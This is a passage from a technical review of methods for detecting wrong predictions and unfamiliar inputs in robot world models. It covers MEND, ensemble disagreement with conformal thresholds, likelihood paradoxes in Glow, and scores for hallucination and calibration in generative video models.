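Here ε is standard Gaussian noise and σ sets its size. The network learns from about 500 recorded trajectories and doesn't see the world model's predictions during training. When it is later given a prediction, it outputs a vector pointing towards the states that could really follow. If the nearest such state is at a distance r and σ is small, the vector's length is about r/σ², and MEND uses the squared length as its warning score. The extra network takes about half as much computation as the predictor.

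MEND was tested on DINO-WM, which represents a frame as a grid of 196 patches. MEND's error vector has a component for each patch, so it can also mark where in the picture the prediction went wrong. Moving the prediction a short way along this vector gives a correction.

Detection was moderately good. A randomly chosen bad prediction scored higher than a randomly chosen good one 80.1% of the time in Wall, a navigation task with a dividing wall, and 69.1% in PointMaze. With a single bell curve fitted to valid states, the figures were 64.8% and 63.1%. If the scores of good and bad predictions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of good predictions would catch about a third of the bad ones in Wall and a sixth in PointMaze. Corrections lowered latent error by 6.4% in Wall and 3.0% in PointMaze, but the paper does not test whether they improve planning.

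These results depend on what counted as a bad prediction. Alrasheed and colleagues labelled a prediction bad if its latent error was above the median. Half the predictions were therefore bad by definition, and mistakes about anything the encoder had dropped could not count.

MEND also does little about incorrect action outcomes. A detector built on the other factor, p(a | z, ẑ), performed at chance (49.0%). Alrasheed and colleagues explain that the world model has received the action, so even its bad predictions tend to look consistent with that action. Giving the action to the score network did not help either. Both environments are deterministic, so errors that lead from one reachable state to another are not irreducible, although the paper describes them as an "aleatoric floor" on what a correction can achieve. They are wrong predictions that the detector misses.

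The method has another blind spot when the future really is uncertain. Suppose the next representation is −1 or +1 with equal probability. A perfectly trained score network gives a prediction x the score

s(x) = (tanh(x/σ²) − x) / σ²

This score is practically zero at both real outcomes, as it should be. It is also exactly zero at x = 0, where the pulls towards the two outcomes cancel, so MEND would rate the impossible compromise as highly as a correct prediction. The blind spot is narrow, since with the paper's σ of 0.39 the score is already 3.1 at x = 0.1. In the original fork, where the chance of left is 70%, the compromise at −0.4 has a score of −3.9. But when two outcomes are equally likely, training on squared error pushes a predictor towards exactly the point where the score is zero. Alrasheed and colleagues leave tests in random environments to future work.

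### Ensembles and conformal thresholds

MEND checks whether a prediction could follow from what came before. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), instead tests whether the model has seen enough data to make the prediction at all. In their example, a simulated car drives towards an obstacle missing from the training data, and the world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. The predicted state looks ordinary, so a check of that state alone would have passed it.

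Seo and colleagues freeze the trained world model and train a separate ensemble of small networks to predict the next representation from the current one and the action. They use five networks for the robot tasks and ten for the car. Each network starts from different random values and outputs a Gaussian. Training makes their predictions similar where data are plentiful, but the networks tend to extrapolate differently where data are missing.

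Their measure of ignorance is the entropy of the networks' combined forecast minus the average entropy of the separate forecasts. For two networks whose Gaussians have the same variance v and centres a distance Δ apart, the version of entropy they use gives

u = ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−Δ²/4v))

The value of u is zero when the networks' predictions are identical and approaches 0.69 when they are completely different. If the centres are 0.2 apart, u is 0.005 when both networks predict a variance of 1, and 0.38 when both predict a variance of 0.01. A spread that all the networks predict therefore does not count as ignorance. At a familiar fork they should all predict a wide Gaussian, which gives a low u, while at the flooded fork their predictions would probably differ.

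Seo and colleagues set the threshold for the score by conformal prediction. For one simulated task, they took 100 recorded trajectories that the networks had not been trained on and found the 95th percentile of u over the steps of each. They sorted these 100 values and used the 96th smallest as the threshold. The value for a new trajectory from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so it falls below the threshold with a probability of 96/101, or just over 95%.

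The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar trajectories but does not ensure that the detector will catch unfamiliar ones. It would hold even if u were a random number unrelated to the robot, so experiments are needed to tell whether the detector works.

In the car simulation, Seo and colleagues trained the system on 1,000 drives that never entered the danger zone. With the ensemble, it correctly identified 95% of unsafe states. When they replaced the ensemble with an estimate of how common the predicted representation was, it identified 56%, because predictions from unfamiliar situations often resembled familiar states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the ensemble's detection rate from 95% to 43%.

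For robots, they built the score into a safety filter. The filter treats any step above the threshold as a failure, along with the failures it has learned from labelled recordings. It works out which actions still leave a way to avoid every failure, and overrides the others. If even the backup action is above the threshold, the robot can stop and wait for a person. In a simulated test, an arm had to pull out the middle of three stacked blocks so that the top one came to rest on the bottom one:

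| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and network disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and total predicted spread | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The filter based on disagreement had the most successes and halved the failure rate. The filter based on total spread had slightly fewer failures, but it flagged ordinary randomness as dangerous and often prevented the arm from finishing. Seo and colleagues also tested a real arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. The tower fell less often with the filter that used the disagreement score than with the filter for known failures alone.

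The world model in these experiments is DreamerV3, a generative model trained with a decoder. The ensemble doesn't use the decoder, so the same method could run on a JEPA. But the results may not carry over fully, because DreamerV3's encoder had to keep enough information to reconstruct the camera images and predict the labelled failures, and a JEPA's encoder isn't trained to do either. Seo and colleagues also point out that a prediction can be wrong even in familiar situations, and that a separate ensemble may not reflect the gaps in what the world model itself has learned.

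### What each tool can reach

The four things that a JEPA might hide call for different tools:

| Tool | Dropped content | Spread of possible futures | Wrong prediction | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image decoder | Yes, if the redrawn frame visibly differs from the real one | Sometimes, as blur | Yes, once the real frame arrives | Sometimes, as a garbled picture |
| Probe | Yes, for a property with labels | Not from a single predicted vector | Yes, for that property, once the outcome is known | No |
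| MEND | No | No | Before the outcome, if the predicted state is unreachable | Not tested |
| Ensemble | No | Yes, as a Gaussian | Only where the networks disagree | Often |

MEND and the ensemble cannot find dropped content because they receive representations and actions, never the frames.

Dropping content can also make a predictable event look random. Suppose smoke always appears just before an alarm, and the encoder keeps the alarm but drops the smoke. In the representations, the alarm then seems to go off at random in 1% of steps. All the networks in the ensemble learn the same small spread, so they agree, and the measured ignorance is almost zero. Training on more recordings makes them agree more closely. MEND accepts a prediction with the alarm off, because that state often follows in the recordings. Both tools treat the alarm as irreducibly uncertain, even though the camera recorded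 the smoke that predicts it.

Someone has to go back to the frames to find the missing smoke. A probe trained on frames labelled for smoke would find it. A decoder might also reveal it, even if nobody had thought of smoke beforehand, because the smoke would be visible in the real frame and absent from the redrawn one. A program could compare the two for every frame while the robot runs. It would need a decoder closer to TwoRoom's than to PushT's, whose ordinary blur could easily hide a wisp of smoke.

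## How well generative models reveal their own errors

Generative world models should make wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs easier to find, because they already have the decoder that an auditor would have to add to a JEPA, and some also assign a probability, or likelihood, to each observation. However, likelihood can be a poor guide to unfamiliar inputs, as researchers have known since 2018, and two recent error detectors for video models do not use it.

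### Likelihoods that favour unfamiliar images

If a model has learned which images are common, it should assign a low likelihood to images unlike its training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* by training Glow on one collection of small images and using it to score others. Glow is the invertible generative model that Lu and colleagues later used to check JEPA-SCORE. The table gives the average log loss in bits per number in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

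| Training images | Test images | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10, new examples | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | A single flat colour | 0.589 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST, new examples | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers, which it had never seen, than to CIFAR-10 images. The difference was about 3,300 bits per image, or just over one bit for each of an image's 3,072 numbers. The same error occurred in two other kinds of generative model, and averaging five Glow models did not correct it. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to animals and vehicles than to house numbers.

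Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the pixel values. The house-number images have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them, so they lie closer to the centre of the distribution, where the density is highest. Making photographs greyer, which pulls their pixel values towards the middle, also raised their likelihood.

Even a perfect model can behave like this. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 numbers is an independent draw from a standard Gaussian, and the model has learned exactly that distribution. Foreign images have the same average but a variance of ½. The expected log density of one number is

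−½ ln 2π − ½ × variance

so the foreign images score 0.25 nats higher per number and 768 nats higher in total. The image with every number at zero scores highest of all, although the model would practically never generate it.

The foreign images are still easy to recognise by their squared length. It averages 3,072 for familiar images, with a standard deviation of 78, and 1,536 for foreign ones, which is almost 20 standard deviations lower. A typicality test uses this idea and flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes this explanation and a rival one, which attributes the foreign images' high likelihoods to errors in the learned density. On the rival view, an accurate model would give house numbers almost no density, because a collection of animals and vehicles contains practically none.

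Neither explanation has led to an agreed solution. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes a new fix and lists others proposed since 2019, including likelihood ratios, corrections for image complexity, and typicality tests. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) corrects the scores of models like Glow without retraining them, and reports that this works on ten pairs of data sets.

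A better generative model may not be better at detecting unfamiliar data either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives an example in which the familiar data follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and the unfamiliar data lie to the right. A model centred far to the left separates the two groups better than the correct model does, even though it fits the familiar data very poorly.

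JEPA-SCORE uses only the Jacobian term of a log density. In Glow, the Gaussian term correctly scored house numbers slightly below CIFAR-10 images, but the Jacobian term reversed the order. JEPA-SCORE could therefore make the same mistake.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, asked whether likelihood itself is a poor way to detect unfamiliar data or whether the problem comes from computing it on pixels. They trained a diffusion model on a classifier's frozen representations instead. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, a random image of a house number got a lower likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 image 93% of the time. Moving to representation space therefore fixed the best-known failure of pixel likelihoods, which is that they tend to be higher for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images.

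The repair did not work on a harder collection of photographs in 200 classes. There the same figure was 52% for similar-looking foreign images, close to chance, and 64% for very different ones. A single Gaussian fitted to the same representations did better, at 71% and 77%, which suggests that the diffusion model had not learned the density well. The classifier had also learned from labels, which JEPAs and video generators normally don't have.

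Järve and colleagues prove that ranking inputs by density is the best possible test for unfamiliar inputs if those inputs are spread evenly over the space. But both the density and the evenness of the spread depend on the choice of coordinates. They also cite a proof that no method can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input from familiar data alone.

### A rare event in the total for a frame

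The tests above scored each image in isolation. A world model that assigns likelihoods scores the next frame given the earlier frames and the action, which is more useful for finding wrong predictions.

However, an increase as small as the 13.8 nats added by the unexpected alarm can easily go unnoticed in the total loss for a frame. At Glow's rate of 3.464 bits per number, the loss for one small CIFAR-10 image is about 7,400 nats. Glow's average losses on its own training images and on new CIFAR-10 images differed by about 166 nats, twelve times the amount the alarm added. A frame of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image. Earlier frames make much of the next one predictable, which lowers the total, but reflections, leaves and camera noise still add to it.

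An auditor can cancel much of this by comparing two models on the same frames. Breaking the loss down by region also helps, but that requires a model that assigns a probability to each part of the picture, and many video models don't.

A diffusion model's training loss gives only a bound on the likelihood. To get a nearly exact value, Järve and colleagues had to solve a differential equation that carries each input back to pure noise, using 50 steps that each run the network several times. Likelihood is even harder to evaluate for generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Nalisnick and colleagues left them out because evaluating their likelihood was an open problem.

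Many video generators, including Cosmos, also predict a compressed code for each frame and then decode it. Any likelihood from such a model is a density over codes, so it depends on the code's units and omits whatever the compression lost. JEPAs that predict a distribution have the same two weaknesses. The compression network is at least trained to reconstruct the frame, which favors codes that preserve an unpredictable lamp. It can still lose small objects, such as the ball that faded in Cosmos's copies.

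### Three stages at which a generated future can fail

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied a generative world model that works on compressed codes. It has 350 million parameters and follows the design of Dreamer 4, a recent model in the same family as DreamerV3. They trained it on 200 simulated control tasks, from robot arms to Atari games, and kept ten more tasks for testing. By hallucination they mean output that looks plausible but departs from what the simulator would do, and they distinguish three kinds:

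- In perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder already redraw the present frame incorrectly. Given an unfamiliar maze, they may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze from training.
- In action-marginalized hallucination, the predicted future hardly depends on the action. The researchers test for this by shuffling the actions between clips. If the prediction error grows by less than 10%, they count the model as ignoring its actions.
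- In scene-diverging hallucination, the prediction drifts into impossible events over several steps, such as a Pong ball that jumps back into play after a point. They count a predicted clip as divergent if it matches the real one no better than repeating the last known frame would.

If a generative world model redraws an unfamiliar maze with the wrong walls, someone who sees only the generated video may not notice. The mistake becomes obvious when the redrawn frame is next to the real one. Redrawn frames were very accurate on the training tasks, but accuracy fell by 21 decibels on the ten new tasks, which means the squared error was roughly 120 times as large. A generative world model can compare its redrawn frames with the real ones while it runs, without an added decoder.

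Hansen and Wang did not use that comparison to predict failures. They propose three other warning scores, none of which needs labels or further training. The first decodes a predicted code ẑ into a frame, encodes the frame again, and measures how far the result is from the start:

u = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

The model generates a code by starting from noise and refining it in a few steps. The second score measures how much the estimate of the final code still changes during the later steps. The third measures how much the next code varies when the model generates it several times from different noise. Each score is divided by the typical amount of motion in the task, because fast scenes raise all three.

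On 9,000 new clips from the training tasks, each score had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value with how bad the prediction was. The next table shows how often a randomly chosen failure scored higher than a randomly chosen success.

| Score | Ignored actions | Divergent scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding and re-encoding | 88.7% | 91.9% |
| Movement during generation | 86.8% | 93.9% |
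| Variation between samples | 87.3% | 93.4% |
| Motion in the scene, used alone | 80.3% | 92.7% |
| Distance to the nearest training data | 81.4% | 73.1% |

The scores clearly help to find clips where the model ignores its actions. For finding divergent scenes, they are hardly better than measuring motion, and the first score is slightly worse. This is probably because failure is defined relative to repeating the last frame. When little moves, repeating the last frame is almost perfect, so even a decent prediction counts as divergent. Dividing by motion then gives these nearly still scenes high warning scores. The correlation of 0.80 has the same weakness, because it also measures success relative to repeating the last frame.

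Two of the scores have weaknesses also found in JEPAs. The first score, like latent error, can be zero when the encoder has discarded information about the alarm lamp. Hansen and Wang treat variation between samples as a sign of what the model has not learned, but it can also reflect real uncertainty about the future, as in S-JEPA. All three scores are distances between codes, so a JEPA with a sampled predictor and an added decoder could also use them.

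Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a shortage of suitable data. Sampling the training tasks equally, instead of in proportion to their length, reduced all three warning scores. They also used the first score to choose which trajectories to record on the new tasks. The table compares this with other ways of collecting 50 trajectories per task. In each case, further training followed. Picture accuracy is in decibels. A negative gain means repeating the last frame would have been more accurate.

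| Extra data | Accuracy of redrawn frames | Gain over repeating the last frame | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | −12.5 | 0.28 |
| Robot does nothing | 34.7 | +0.7 | 0.16 |
| Random actions | 35.8 | +2.7 | 0.23 |
| Chosen by warning score | 36.1 | +3.0 | 0.33 |
| Human play | 37.1 | +3.9 | 0.36 |

Choosing data by the warning score worked nearly as well as having people play. But the first three rows show that pixel accuracy can mislead just as latent error can. Extra data from an idle robot made the generated frames far more accurate, yet the task score fell from 0.28 to 0.23. Each score comes from only three attempts at each of ten tasks, so the drop may be chance, but planning did not improve with the frames. Min and colleagues found a similar mismatch on two tasks, where DreamerV3's larger errors affected its choices less than its smaller ones did.

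### Confidence from an added probe

In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) wanted a video model to output the probability that each small part of a predicted frame is accurate, rather than just a warning score. Their model takes a frame and a robot's planned actions, generates a compressed code for the video that follows, and decodes the code into frames.

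A second network, called a probe, reads the video model's internal activity along with the action. For each number in the generated code, the probe outputs a probability q that the number is within a chosen distance ε of the correct one. During training, the real video is encoded to get the correct numbers, and y is 1 if the generated number is within ε and 0 if not. One version of the loss is the Brier score, (q − y)², which, like the log score, rewards stating the true probability. In the main version, the user can set ε after training. Training the probe does not change the video model.

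Mei and colleagues judged the result by calibration error. They sorted the predictions into 20 bins by stated confidence and measured the gap in each bin between that confidence and the share of predictions that were accurate. They then averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. On DROID, a varied collection of robot recordings, the average gap was 7.3 percentage points and the largest was 17.4.

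Good calibration alone does not show that the probe can find mistakes. If 90% of all the numbers are accurate, a probe that always outputs 90% has a calibration error of zero but cannot tell good patches from bad ones. The correlation between confidence and actual error is a better test. It should be negative, with high confidence where error is low, but it was weak. It was −0.15 on DROID. On Bridge, a set of recordings of one type of robot arm, it was −0.17 for the version with an adjustable ε and −0.37 for a version with ε fixed in advance. Generating several videos and measuring how much they differed gave a correlation of 0.42 with the error, slightly stronger than the 0.36 reported for the probe in the same comparison, but it takes much more computation.

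The team then tested the model on unfamiliar inputs, using a real robot in a toy kitchen. They changed the background, lighting, clutter, target object or gripper, and recorded ten trajectories for each change. The average calibration error across all 50 was 10 percentage points, so the model's stated confidence stayed fairly close to its actual accuracy as the videos got worse. Under strange lighting, for example, the model gradually recoloured the scene to resemble its training data, and the probe marked the recoloured areas as uncertain.

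That is encouraging, but 50 trajectories are few. Mei and colleagues report calibration and example pictures, not how many unfamiliar scenes the method would catch at a given false-alarm rate. They acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee holds only for data like the training data. Generating the video with noise levels that vary between frames raised the average calibration error to 33 points.

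This method does not require a generative model. The probe uses the model's internal activity to predict whether a code is close to the encoder's code for the real frame. Researchers could train the same kind of probe on a JEPA's predictor, using latent error to decide what counts as accurate. Either probe would miss errors about anything the encoder had dropped. The video model's advantage is that Mei and colleagues can lay the doubtful areas over a picture that the user understands.

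### Latent and input-level prediction under noise

Two studies compare the approaches directly, though both measure performance and not the detection of errors. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, start with a mathematical argument about the width k of the representation. For each action, they consider a table of how often each observation follows each other one. A representation with k numbers can capture at most the k strongest patterns in the table, which leaves an error of

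σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …

where the σ's are the strengths of the patterns, in falling order. A wider representation reduces this error but has more to learn from the same amount of data, which raises their bound on a second kind of error. They treat predicting the whole observation as the extreme case, with nothing left out and the most to learn. These are upper bounds, so they show why a narrower representation might help without proving that it does.

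The theory also gives a condition under which low loss guarantees good plans. For a one-step plan, the shortfall in the chance of reaching the goal is at most a constant times the square root of the excess training loss on the action where that excess is largest. A low average loss over recorded actions does not guarantee a good plan, which fits the finding that planners tend to select actions on which the model is wrong.

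In the experiment, a planner had to push a simulated point to a target. The observation combined features of the point's position and speed with random numbers unrelated to the task. One model predicted a representation of the observation three steps ahead, and the other predicted the observation itself. They performed about equally well on easy tasks. On long tasks with more noise, the planner succeeded clearly more often with the model that predicted the representation.

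The setting that Cui and colleagues call the noise level favours this result. Raising it increases the weight that the training loss gives to predicting the random numbers, without adding noise to the observation. Only the model that predicts observations has that term in its loss. The experiment therefore shows that a model performs worse when its training puts more weight on something unpredictable, but not how either model would perform with noisier cameras.

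In *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026) show how much such comparisons depend on the setup. They mixed four signal variables and four distracting ones into 20 observed numbers, then measured how well a linear probe could recover the signal from a four-number representation. As in Huang's similar "noisy TV" tests, the JEPA at first looked far better than a variational autoencoder, whose representation lost almost all of the signal as the distraction grew.

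But the JEPA had been trained to predict the next step and the autoencoder had not. Adding prediction to the autoencoder raised its score from about zero to between 10% and 20%, still below the score of a random projection of the observations. The researchers then tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. With strong distraction, the first four components held the distraction and the next four held the signal, more accurately than the JEPA did. Much of the autoencoder's failure therefore came from being limited to four numbers, which it used to encode whatever varied most.

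Their solution was an autoencoder with a wider representation and a gate. It uses the whole representation to reconstruct the observation but only the four most predictable numbers to forecast. It matched or outperformed the JEPA in nearly every setting, although it had trouble when there was no distraction. The system is small and linear, so the result may not extend to video. The design is useful to an auditor because the numbers that the gate excludes remain in the representation, where a probe can still find an alarm that the forecast leaves out.

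None of the studies reviewed here trains a JEPA and a generative model of the same size on the same data and compares how easily people or monitors can detect their errors. The closest evidence is V-JEPA's lead over a pixel predictor in surprise tests, but the two models were trained on different data. A fair comparison would test both models on the same simulator-defined failures, give each its best detector, and count the failures caught at the same false-alarm rate. It would also include failures involving something the JEPA's encoder had dropped.

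### A shared yardstick and visible mistakes

Generating observations has two advantages that do not depend on such a comparison. The first is that every model must match the same recording, whatever its internal representation. animajumdar (2026), a robotics researcher who has used Google's video model Veo to test robot controllers, points out in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* that predicting future frames is an unambiguous task with standard measures of success. If two models both assign probabilities to the frames, the difference in their log losses has a clear meaning, whereas rescaling a JEPA's representation changes its latent error.

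For most video models, researchers do not report log losses and often use measures such as LPIPS instead. LPIPS passes the generated and real frames through a fixed image network and compares the resulting representations. It is therefore also an error in representation space and can miss differences that the network does not represent. But everyone uses the same network, and the model being tested cannot lower its error by changing that network. JEPA researchers could do something similar by translating each model's predictions into the representations of one agreed encoder, though the translation would add its own errors.

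The second advantage is that people can look at the output. Current video models make objects duplicate, vanish, change shape or appear from nowhere, and a viewer can notice a carrot appearing in a robot's gripper without knowing anything about the model. Software can also do some of this checking. animajumdar suggests generating several videos and having a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, reject the unrealistic ones. A robot controller that expects camera images can also run inside a video model, so engineers can watch how it would behave before they use a real robot.

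Inspection works best for mistakes that look strange. A model can generate a realistic video of a car turning left when the car will actually turn right, or a realistic maze with walls in the wrong places. To find these mistakes, someone has to compare the predictions with what happened. A single video also shows only one possible future, so a viewer would have to generate many more and count how often that future appears to tell whether the model gave it a 70% chance or a 1% chance.
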